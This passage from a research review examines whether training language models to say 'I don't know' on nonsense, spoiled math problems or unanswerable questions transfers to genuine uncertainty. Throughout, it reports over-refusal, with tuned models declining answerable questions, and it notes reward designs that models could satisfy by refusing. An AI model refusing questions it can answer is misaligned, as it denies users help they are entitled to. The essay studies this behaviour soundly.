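| SelfAware | 17.0% | 34.8% | 95.5% |

The prompts explicitly told the two comparison models that they could refuse, so permission alone does not produce rates like those in the last column. A model that learned to be unsure about obscure facts was also unsure about mice catching cats, which on its face is strong evidence of transfer.

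Every question in the table calls for abstention, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. SelfAware also contains 2,337 answerable questions, chosen to resemble the unanswerable ones, but Zhang and colleagues left them out.

Other figures in the same paper help to separate honest abstention from a general reluctance to answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant in which "I don't know" replaces the answer, and which refuses even more often on the three sets (97.7%, 99.5% and 98.6%). They trained it on factual questions from 15 topics in a collection called ParaRel, then tested it on new questions from those topics and on 16 other topics. All of these questions have answers. The paper reports how many questions the tuned model answered and how well the untuned model did on those same questions, which is enough to work out what the tuned model declined:

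| LLaMA-7B on ParaRel | Declined, of questions the untuned model got wrong | Declined, of questions the untuned model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in training | 80% | 16% |
| New topics | 84% | 49% |

The second column shows over-refusal. On new topics the tuned model was just as cautious about questions it had been unable to answer, but its judgment about when to be cautious transferred badly, and it also declined about half of the questions it had been able to answer. It still distinguished between the two groups, so this is not blanket refusal.

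The main version of R-Tuning trains a model to give an answer and then mark it as sure or unsure. This allows another check that a model can't pass just by being reluctant to answer. Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and calculated average precision, which is higher when right answers rank ahead of wrong ones. On HaluEval, a set of answerable questions from outside the training data, LLaMA-7B scored 77.2 after R-Tuning and 76.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 80.4 and 75.7, respectively. Both models improved, but by much less than the large rise in refusal rates suggests.

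This kind of over-refusal may be hard to avoid. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) finds significant over-refusal after refusal tuning and proposes two causes. One is that two questions with almost the same internal representation can get opposite targets because the model happened to answer only one correctly. The other is that "I don't know" labels go out of date as the model learns.

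### Unanswerable mathematics

Shi and colleagues started with a side effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. They found that after standard training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, refused 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. They call this drop the hallucination tax.

Their remedy was to mix in problems that look solvable and aren't. They gave another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems drawn largely from competitions, and asked it to spoil them in one of five ways:

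- **Deleting key information.** A girl's parents pledge money for each kilometer of a race, and the new version omits the length of the race.
- **Making key information vague.** "20 white pebbles" becomes "more than 20 white pebbles".
- **Adding an unrealistic condition.** A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- **Asking about something unrelated.** Three people share marbles, and the question is how many a fourth person has.
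- **Deleting the question.** A problem about two sisters' ages ends with "How?"

The instructions told o3-mini to try to solve each new version and to avoid words such as "unspecified" or "missing", which would reveal that the problem was unanswerable. It could also leave a problem unchanged if no natural change was possible. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and judged about 87% of o3-mini's problems to be properly unanswerable, against 67% for GPT-4o. Their agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which suggests that this is hard to judge. Given the 87% figure, roughly one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems may have had the wrong target.

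In the main experiment, spoiled problems replaced 10% of the training set. A correct answer to a solvable problem earned 1, "I don't know" to a spoiled one earned 1, and everything else earned 0. Suppose a model thinks a problem has probability q of being spoiled, and that it would solve the problem with probability p if it were intact. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and abstaining earns q, so answering pays when

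p > q/(1 − q)

If the model could not distinguish spoiled problems from intact ones, q would equal the mixing ratio. The threshold for answering would then be about 0.11 at a 10% mix, 0.43 at 30%, and 1 at 50%, where answering would never do better than abstaining. The mixing ratio therefore sets a general level of caution, on top of anything the model learns about detecting spoiled problems.

Shi and colleagues compared refusal rates after standard training and after training with the 10% mix on three sets of unanswerable questions: their own held-out problems, word problems written by people (UMWP), and the unanswerable part of SelfAware.

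| Model | Own held-out problems | UMWP | SelfAware (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 |

The SelfAware results are the main evidence for transfer, since SelfAware includes questions about aliens and philosophy, which the spoiled problems did not cover. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned more than surface-level heuristics.

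The table also contains some awkward details for that conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B refused more often on factual questions than on the kind of problem it had trained on. Perhaps questions about aliens are just easier to recognize as unanswerable, but a model that had become reluctant to answer anything outside mathematics would produce the same pattern. The small mathematics model is odder still. It learned almost nothing about refusing unanswerable mathematics at this ratio, and yet its refusals on SelfAware doubled. Whatever caused that increase, it can't have been the transfer of a skill the model didn't have. (At a 30% mix it did learn, and its average refusal rate across the three sets rose to about 0.9.)

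Accuracy on solvable problems fell, usually slightly. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B went from 0.90 to 0.88, the instruction-tuned version from 0.90 to 0.85 and Llama from 0.83 to 0.79. On MATH-500, the Qwen models lost nothing and Llama lost 0.03. The largest losses were on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, where the three Qwen models fell by 0.07 to 0.10. That test has only 40 problems, so a drop of 0.10 is four problems, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy fell further when the mix included more spoiled problems. At a 50% mix, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 0.55 to 0.45.

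The study has a proper control for mathematics. The models declined most of the spoiled problems but still solved nearly as many intact ones as before, so a general reluctance to answer can't explain the result. Shi and colleagues, too, used only the unanswerable part of SelfAware, so they had no such control for factual questions, which are their evidence that the lesson transfers to another subject.

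Much of the rise from 0.09 to 0.99 may be a return of the tendency to refuse that standard reinforcement learning had removed. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with no extra training, refused 71% of the same SelfAware questions. The two studies used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

Shi and colleagues ended every question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The models with standard training saw the same instruction and almost never gave that reply, so the instruction doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of models. But the training rewarded caution only when the prompt included that instruction, and real users seldom include one.

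*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) describes a comparison model that learned to abstain without a prompt inviting it to. Its training set combined 23,056 of the spoiled problems with 56,780 solvable ones, all under the same plain mathematics prompt. After further reinforcement learning, the 14-billion-parameter version had an abstention rate of 26.1% under an ordinary prompt. But it abstained much more than the model trained with the paper's own method, and was less accurate on answerable questions.

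### Tests that include answerable questions

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on the spoiled problems together with solvable mathematics, trivia and questions that need long answers. On short questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a mistake 0. Like the earlier studies, theirs reports SelfAware results only for unanswerable questions, where one version of Qwen3-4B went from 53.9% to 96.5%. But they also tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that have answers and were not in the training data.

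On SimpleQA, the same model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. It kept two-thirds of its right answers and less than a fifth of its wrong ones, which suggests some ability to tell them apart, but the evidence is weak because it had so few right answers to begin with. It got about 88% of the questions it still answered wrong, compared with 96% before training. A user would see far fewer false statements but have little more reason to believe the answers the model still gave.

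*Abstain-R1* comes closest to using the varied examples that proponents of this view recommend. Liang and colleagues first trained a three-billion-parameter model on 4,600 examples from subjects including medicine, ethics and reading comprehension, with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They then applied reinforcement learning with the spoiled mathematics problems. For an unanswerable problem, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, which makes it harder to score well by automatically saying "I don't know".

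They tested the result on two benchmarks that the model had not seen. On SelfAware, again with unanswerable questions only, refusals rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. The high starting figure shows how little a good score on this set demands. The other benchmark, Abstain-QA, includes answerable questions:

| Part of Abstain-QA | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
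| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 35.8% → 60.6% | 8.6% → 12.0% |
| Carnatic music | 39.7% → 45.5% | 35.4% → 38.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15.0% → 14.6% | 4.6% → 2.6% |
| Overall | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |

This is better evidence for transfer than any SelfAware score. Overall, correct refusals rose by ten points and incorrect ones by less than two, while accuracy on answerable questions stayed at about 53%. Nearly all of the improvement came from PopQA. The model became no more cautious on exam questions. On Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India that the model knew little about, it declined answerable questions almost as often as unanswerable ones.

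Liang and colleagues also report results by subject on a test they built from the same sources as their training examples. In mathematics, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 6.4% to 68.6%, and refusals of answerable ones fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. In world knowledge, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 20.5% to 58.5%, but refusals of answerable ones also rose, from 21.5% to 39.0%. The reinforcement learning had penalized needless refusals only in mathematics. As with R-Tuning on new topics, the model became more cautious in a wider range of subjects than it learned to be selective in.

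Under that penalty, answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem earned −1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so a model that could not solve a problem did better by guessing. The reward therefore teaches a model to recognize unanswerable questions but discourages it from abstaining on answerable ones it can't solve. Removing the penalty raised refusals of unanswerable questions from 68.1% to 82.4%, but also raised refusals of answerable ones from 20.4% to 36.2%.

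In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models directly to abstain on questions they can't answer, without labels for which problems are too hard. A right answer earns 1, a mistake 0 and an abstention a value c in between, and a modified training objective keeps the model from always abstaining. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems all have answers, setting c to 0.8 instead of 0 cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. A model that had only become more reluctant to answer would have lost most of its correct answers too. If the model with c = 0 attempted every problem, the model with c = 0.8 got about 18% right and 9% wrong and abstained on the rest, so a third of its answers were still wrong. The training problems were also mathematics, so the AIME result supports the idea that a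 model can learn to judge its own chances of being right, but not that this judgment carries over to another subject.

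## The view that models learn a surface cue

On the second view, training on nonsense teaches a model to recognize that kind of nonsense and little else. A film-review classifier trained on thousands of reviews whose words were sorted alphabetically, all labeled "invalid", learns to recognize sorted text. That already brings the loss on those examples close to zero, so nothing pushes the model to learn more. If this is right, the model should reliably detect the kind of nonsense it trained on, detect other kinds inconsistently, and be no more cautious than before about fluent questions it can't answer.

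### Confidence on destroyed sentences

The central evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two texts are paraphrases, and whether a review is positive. They then destroyed the test sentences in nine ways. Three of these rearrange the words by sorting them, reversing them, or shuffling them so that no two neighbors stay together. A fourth, for tasks with two texts, replaces one text with a sorted copy of the other.

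Four more start from an estimate of how much each word contributes to the model's prediction. One deletes the less important half of the words, another replaces that half with random words, and a third replaces it with repeats of an important word. The fourth replaces one text with a single important word from the other. The ninth uses a phrase-based translation system trained on very little data to turn the first sentence of a pair into the second. It combines phrases into gibberish such as "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning."

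Crowd workers found 80% to 100% of the destroyed sentences incomprehensible, depending on the method, compared with 8% of the originals. RoBERTa's labels and confidence changed little. On MNLI, the main dataset for the sentence-pair task, it gave the same label as before to 79% of the sorted sentences, where chance would be 33%. Its average confidence across all nine methods was about 95%, compared with 98% on intact sentences. Other workers tried to label the destroyed sentences, reconstructing them as best they could. They got 35% right, close to guessing among three labels, compared with 77% on intact sentences.

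Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues helps explain the classifier's behavior. They trained new classifiers only on shuffled sentences and tested them on proper ones. The film-review classifier scored 92%, only about two points less than one trained on proper reviews. Shuffled text therefore still contains much of what these classifiers use. If a classifier classifies a review mainly by words such as "dull", shuffling the review leaves that evidence almost unchanged.

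This is a serious reason to doubt that the training will transfer. A developer who trains this classifier to be unsure on shuffled reviews wants it to detect when evidence is missing, but shuffling doesn't remove the evidence the classifier uses. The classifier can reduce the new loss only by finding some other difference between shuffled and unshuffled reviews, and the obvious one is word order.

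### Confidence penalties and nonsense

The classifier may have been overconfident only in general, in which case a mild correction on ordinary examples might be enough. Gupta and colleagues tried three such corrections. Label smoothing, described earlier, softens the targets. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number after training. The table shows the results on MNLI, with agreement defined as the share of destroyed sentences that keep their original label.

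| Method | Expected calibration error | Agreement, reordered text | Agreement, words deleted or replaced | Agreement, translation gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 82.4% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.06 | 81.9% | 59.5% | 56.3% |
| Focal loss | 0.05 | 80.4% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.09 | 81.5% | 59.2% | 57.0% |

Calibration improved in every case, but the response to nonsense barely changed. Agreement is an odd measure for this purpose, though, because it depends only on which label the model picks, not on how confident the model is. Temperature scaling can't change which logit is largest, so it shouldn't affect agreement. The small differences in the last row presumably come from something else, such as a different run.

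A better test is whether the corrected confidence separates sense from nonsense. Gupta and colleagues corrected it by dividing the logits by 3.21. With three labels, and the remaining probability split evenly, this turns a confidence of 0.98 into about 0.68 and one of 0.95 into about 0.61, so both fall a long way but stay close together. They then rejected every input whose corrected confidence was below a threshold, chosen to lose no more than about 3% of accuracy on ordinary inputs. This caught 58% of the nonsense on MNLI and only 29% on a collection of paraphrase questions.

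They did not run this threshold test on label smoothing or focal loss, and they did not try the entropy penalty of Pereyra and colleagues, a close relative of label smoothing. The penalty is unlikely to do much better, since training with it also includes no nonsense inputs. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, add a reason for doubt. These penalties are meant to prevent overfitting, which grows as training goes on, but Feng and colleagues found that versions of a model saved early in training were about as confident on nonsense as later ones.

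### What training on one kind of junk covers

Training on the nonsense itself worked far better. Gupta and colleagues gave RoBERTa an extra "invalid" label and trained it on all nine kinds of nonsense. It then identified between 95% and nearly 100% of new examples of the same kinds, depending on the task. Accuracy on intact MNLI sentences fell from 87.3% to 85.4%, and accuracy on the other tasks changed by less than 1.5 points. Entropy regularization with a threshold identified somewhat fewer nonsense examples, from 89% to 99%.

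These figures alone are compatible with any of the three views, since the test used the same kinds of nonsense as the training. To see what carried over to other kinds, Gupta and colleagues trained nine models, each on one kind of nonsense, and tested each model on all nine. The table shows some of the results, as the share of nonsense each model labeled "invalid".

| Trained on | Shuffled words | Half the words deleted | Half the words replaced | Translation gibberish |
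|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted words | 99% | 29% | 41% | 49% |
| Sorted copy of the other text | 68% | <1% | 1% | <1% |
| Half the words deleted | 94% | 95% | 83% | 42% |
| Half the words replaced | 49% | 19% | 99% | 65% |
| Translation gibberish | 21% | 59% | 77% | 99% |

The first row is what the surface-cue view predicts. A model trained on sorted words caught nearly all shuffled text, which looks much the same, but missed about 70% of sentences with half their words deleted. The second row is more extreme, as the model caught one in 2,000 examples of translation gibberish. In its training examples, the second text always contained exactly the words of the first, and the model seems to have learned to look for that.

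Gupta and colleagues conclude that the training transfers within a family of transformations, and that catching deleted words or translation gibberish requires training on those types. The second part is correct but leaves out how well training on deleted words transferred to other types. The model trained on deleted words also caught 91% to 98% of each of the four kinds of reordered text, 99% of text with repeated words and 83% of text with random replacements. Translation gibberish was the only type it mostly missed.

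This exception may not show that the right junk can teach the general lesson. Deletion leaves neighboring words that don't fit together, as in "a–n won do to franchise", and so do shuffling, repetition and random replacement. The model may have learned to notice such neighbors. It would then catch all of these but miss the output of a translation system that works in whole phrases, because the words inside each phrase fit. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the model learned a broader cue than the others did, but still one about the form of the text. It is less likely that the model simply rejected everything, since it passed 58% of the gibberish, but the transfer results don't include false alarms on intact sentences, so this is hard to rule out completely.

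The human judgments also suggest that the models weren't checking for meaning. Crowd workers found only 80% of the translation gibberish incomprehensible, yet the model trained on it rejected 99%. For sentences with deleted words, the figures are 86% and 95%. Each model apparently rejected many sentences that readers could follow, because they were produced by the same process as the rest.

### Inputs cut down to a word or two

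Feng and colleagues made a different sort of nonsense by removing words from questions that a model answered correctly. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the model's prediction, for as long as its answer stayed the same, and tried several orders of removal to find the shortest version. One question, about a passage on Nikola Tesla, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model still gave the right answer when only "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

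This was typical. Questions about passages and questions about pictures both shrank to 2.3 words on average, and statements in a sentence-pair task shrank to 1.5. People could no longer do well on the shortened versions, and their score on the passage questions, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 81 to 32.

Feng and colleagues then trained the models to have high entropy on the shortened inputs, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Afterwards, the same search could not shorten inputs as far. It cut reading questions to 5.0 words on average, and the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The other two tasks improved less. Statements in the sentence-pair task still shrank to 2.2 words, less than one word longer than before the training.

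For comparison, Feng and colleagues trained models on inputs that they had shortened to the same lengths by removing words at random. This improved neither accuracy nor how far the search could shorten an input. Yet crowd workers who saw both kinds of shortened input side by side had hardly any preference between them. If the models had learned to be unsure about inputs that are meaningless to people, both kinds should have helped. Only the inputs selected to exploit the model's own overconfidence did. Random shortening may often have removed the words the model relied on, so that it was already less sure and had less to learn, but Feng and colleagues don't report its confidence on those inputs.

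### Repeats on current models

RoBERTa-base and the networks that Feng and colleagues used are small by today's standards, and each did only one task, so a large language model may not behave the same way on nonsense. Among these older models, larger size did not help. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 models on MNLI, and all of them kept their original label on 67% to 76% of the nonsense inputs, with the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa doing slightly worse than the small ones.

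In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran similar tests on eight language models in November 2026, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They removed all the nouns from sentence pairs, or shuffled the words, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. If chance is 33%, a model that drops from 90% to 65% has kept 56%. Without nouns, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI, and the top of that range is about what RoBERTa kept. The same seven kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a collection whose writers set out to fool strong models.

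Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether the models were robust because they remembered MNLI from their training text. They looked for signs of exposure, including exact matches in the published training data of two models, and found no link between exposure and robustness. They also wrote new items that no model could have seen. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on items in MNLI's style than on items without its known giveaways, such as a "not" that signals a contradiction. Removing the small grammatical words that carry these giveaways reversed the advantage. So current models still use the sort of cue that can keep their answer the same when a sentence loses its meaning.

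The eighth model, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers. It kept about as much accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI (38% and 43%), which may mean that reasoning reduces reliance on cues. But the test covered only one such model and 400 items per task.

This repeats only half of Gupta and colleagues' work. The prompt asked for one word out of "entailment, neutral, or contradiction", so the models could not abstain, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not train them to be unsure. Some models reacted to the damage by giving the same label to almost everything. Muse Glimmer 30B did so for at least 96% of the items without nouns in three of the collections. Repeating the transfer table on current models would be more informative about abstention, but no one seems to have done this.

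Such a repeat would also need to reconsider what counts as nonsense. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) finds that language models often explain a scrambled expression correctly even when they fail to restore its order. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tested five models on prompts damaged to varying degrees and found that accuracy fell steadily as the damage grew. Misspellings did less harm than deleted or replaced words. When a model can still recover the question, training it to say "I don't know" only teaches it to react to the damage.

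### Dependence on an invitation to abstain

A language model can also pick up cues from its instructions. In many of the studies in which models learn to abstain, every prompt includes permission to do so. *Honesty over Accuracy* included it throughout training, as did Shi and colleagues. A model trained this way could have learned to abstain when it lacks grounds for an answer, or to abstain more readily when the prompt includes that permission.

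Wang and colleagues tested this directly in December 2025. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the share of unanswerable questions the model handled correctly fell to zero. They conclude that the ability to refuse depends strongly on the instruction, and advise developers to include one in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

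The result is striking because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies a model produces. If the model says "I don't know" only when the instruction invites it to, it is never rewarded for saying so on prompts without the instruction. Wang and colleagues report this experiment in two paragraphs and don't investigate the cause.

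*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* demonstrates a more general way a cue can control behavior. The researchers first trained a language model to follow different policies in different contexts, then gave it identical questions under two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning under either tag drove performance under the other to zero. Because they built the model to behave this way, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

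Removing the invitation to abstain probably doesn't normally reduce abstention to zero. The comparison model in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* abstained without an invitation, perhaps because its training examples never included one and so it didn't learn to depend on it.

Instructions also affect abstention by degrees. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) raises or lowers a model's overall refusal rate by changing how strongly the instructions encourage refusal and how many of the examples in the prompt show it. Kirichenko and colleagues find that a well-designed system prompt increases abstention but does not fix what they regard as an inability to reason about uncertainty. Inviting a model to abstain might therefore make it more willing to do so without making it better at choosing when. A model that can already judge when to abstain, but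 does so only when invited, would need only a better prompt. If the model had learned only the phrase, it would abstain on the wrong questions.

The same study by Wang and colleagues offers some evidence against the narrow reading. They report that the caution their models learned on short questions carried over to requests for long answers. On FactScore, a test that asks for accounts of people and checks each claim, Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of requests. But the training also included long answers, which earned the main part of their reward only if every claim in them was correct. A refusal makes no claims. If the training grader counted answers with no claims as correct, as the test did, the models had a direct incentive to refuse long requests, and their refusals would not require any transfer from short questions.

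### From questions about dates to other questions

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between subjects using both answerable and unanswerable questions. Most of the studies on SelfAware left out the answerable ones. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on TimeQA, where each question comes with a passage and is about a fact at a particular time. Some questions have no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina during a period when she had no husband. The models learned to reply "No Answer" to these through either supervised fine-tuning on the correct replies or reinforcement learning.

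Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on three collections that don't depend on dates. SQuAD v2 also pairs questions with passages, and about half of the 3,000 sampled questions have no answer in the passage. MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) are multiple-choice, and Zhou and colleagues made 12% of the items unanswerable by deleting the correct option. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions declined, followed by the share of answerable questions declined, both calculated from the counts they report.

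| Model and training | SQuAD v2 | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no extra training | 12.6% / 1.3% | 7.1% / 3.4% | 2.9% / 2.5% |
| 7B, supervised | 69.4% / 22.5% | 17.4% / 5.2% | 13.8% / 7.6% |
| 1.5B, no extra training | 82.7% / 71.3% | 7.5% / 5.9% | 15.0% / 15.2% |
| 1.5B, supervised | 68.7% / 45.3% | 11.7% / 7.6% | 17.9% / 9.1% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement | 0.7% / 0.3% | 3.3% / 0.1% | 2.1% / 0.1% |

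The larger model's supervised training clearly transferred to SQuAD v2. The model declined far more of the unanswerable questions, and although it also declined more of the answerable ones, the gap between the two rates widened from 11 points to 47. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice collections, and it nearly vanished there when the training questions came from the harder half of TimeQA. Transfer was therefore greatest where the new task resembled the training task, with a passage to search and an answer that might not be in it. This pattern is consistent with the model learning a surface cue, but also with it learning to check whether a passage contains the answer, a skill of little use on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is missing.

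Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. On new TimeQA questions like those it was trained on, the 1.5B model declined 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones. On SQuAD v2, it declined 11 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, far fewer than before training. In one case, it answered that the Netherlands no longer uses a certain pharmacy symbol, although the passage said the symbol is often used there.

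The surface-cue view can explain this if the model had learned to associate "No Answer" with questions about dates. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute it to overconfidence from the training, which is also plausible, since only 12% of the training questions were unanswerable and answering was usually right. When they raised that share to 50%, the model declined all 2,866 questions in the TimeQA test. Whichever explanation is right, the model had not learned to look for support in a passage and abstain when it found none. A larger model might have, but they trained none above seven billion parameters and used reinforcement learning only on models with 1.5 billion or fewer.

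These results agree with older ones. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) cites work from 2021 in which models trained on SQuAD's unanswerable questions did poorly on material from other sources. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), models trained to refuse one kind of false answer refused only 28% of another kind.

### Whether variety cures narrow cues

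Proponents of transfer can reply to most of this that the developer should have shown the model more varied nonsense. The image experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues support them, because variety helped there.

The reply is harder to assess for destroyed text, because Gupta and colleagues trained each model on either one kind of it or all nine. A more informative experiment would train on eight kinds and test on the ninth. Their table gives a rough idea of what to expect. No model trained on a single other kind caught more than 59% of the text with deleted words or 65% of the translation gibberish, though training on several kinds together might do better than the best of them alone. The table also suggests that which kinds are used matters as much as how many, since training on deleted words taught a model more than training on most of the others did.

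Even if variety taught a model to detect every kind of broken text, the model would still have no reason to abstain when someone asks in good English where the invented chemist Odalie Brennick studied. That question is well formed, unlike all nine kinds of broken text, so adding a tenth kind would not help. To rule out bad form as the cue, the developer has to include fluent questions without answers and odd-looking questions with answers.

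Fluent questions also contain surface cues. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that models given only the question, without the text that might answer it, could predict with over 70% accuracy whether real search questions had an answer. In a sample of the unanswerable ones, 13% contained telltale phrases such as "which of the following", left over from a list that the user had not copied. Accuracy was 63% for SQuAD, whose writers made the unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones, so careful writing reduced the cues but did not remove them.

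The evidence on training with fluent, varied examples is better than the evidence on training with garbled text, but it is still mixed. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers matched to what they already knew, then tested them on three kinds of unanswerable question: false premises, invented concepts, and real questions with some nouns replaced by things that don't exist. Each set had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. One method recognized substantially more of the unanswerable questions in all three sets, which a cue specific to one set could not explain. But that method also refused ordinary factual questions most often, so part of the gain may come from a general reluctance to answer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that tuned abstention struggles to generalize across subjects and that fine-tuning can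 even erode it.

Commercial models have become much better at rejecting one kind of fluent nonsense. Arena, which compares AI models, tested 88 model configurations on 100 meaningless questions built from real technical terms. The models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. The share rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 among Anthropic's models, and from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4 among OpenAI's. Longer reasoning often made no difference or reduced the score. Arena takes this as a sign that the ability comes more from specific training than from model size or reasoning.

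That is a reasonable guess, and it counts against the claim that models can learn to spot only badly formed nonsense. But the companies have not published how they trained these models, so outsiders can't tell whether the questions resemble the training examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers. All 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to every technical question would have come first.

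## The view that models learn to detect unfamiliarity

A language model's internal activity already differs between subjects that appeared often in its training text and subjects that appeared rarely or never. On the third view, training teaches the model to say "I don't know" when that activity indicates an unfamiliar subject. This view lies between the other two because the model responds to more than word order, but its caution depends on how familiar the subject is, not on whether the answer is true.

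### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of this view in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider what a model can learn from a training example about something it does not know. When a question is familiar, earlier training has already linked it to its answer, and further training only has to bring out that link. An unfamiliar question has no such link, so the model could only memorize the answer. This is harder, and memorizing one obscure person's birthday does not help the model answer questions about another's.

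The model can still reduce its loss by learning what sort of reply unfamiliar questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call the best reply of this kind a "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the target reply or reward for example i, and L is the loss. P is the same for every question. With cross-entropy loss, the best P simply copies how often each target occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those targets are B and half are C, the blind guess gives each letter 0.5, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. An even spread over A, B, C and D would have a loss of about 1.39. If every target is "I don't know", the loss can fall almost to zero without the model learning a single fact.

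Kang and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns a default guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a question is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. In both sets, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across the four letters. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly in the first set, but in the second they were split evenly between B and C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread across all four letters, and the second's moved toward B and C.

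The second model learned from its unfamiliar examples to favor B and C when unsure, and there is nothing honest about that habit. On this account, answering "I don't know" is the same sort of habit, though its wording is more useful.

### Where the "I don't know" labels go

Kang and colleagues then ran an experiment with "I don't know" itself, using the trivia collection TriviaQA. The untuned model answered each question 12 times, and they counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different targets:

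| Targets in training | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change in how often the model abstains |

The third model, the important control, was trained on exactly as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but its abstentions were unrelated to which questions it could answer. The number of labels therefore can't explain the second model's behavior, which depended on the labels coinciding with a difference the model could detect.

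Kang and colleagues did not test nonsense, but their account implies that training on shuffled questions should make a model cautious about invented chemists only if the shuffling keeps the model from recognizing the subject.

Reinforcement learning works in a similar way, except that the fallback is whichever response has the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. On a question with four options, a random guess averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first scheme guessed more and the model trained with the second abstained more. Both models had learned to abstain on a large share of questions before reinforcement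 learning began, so the second did not have to discover abstention by chance.

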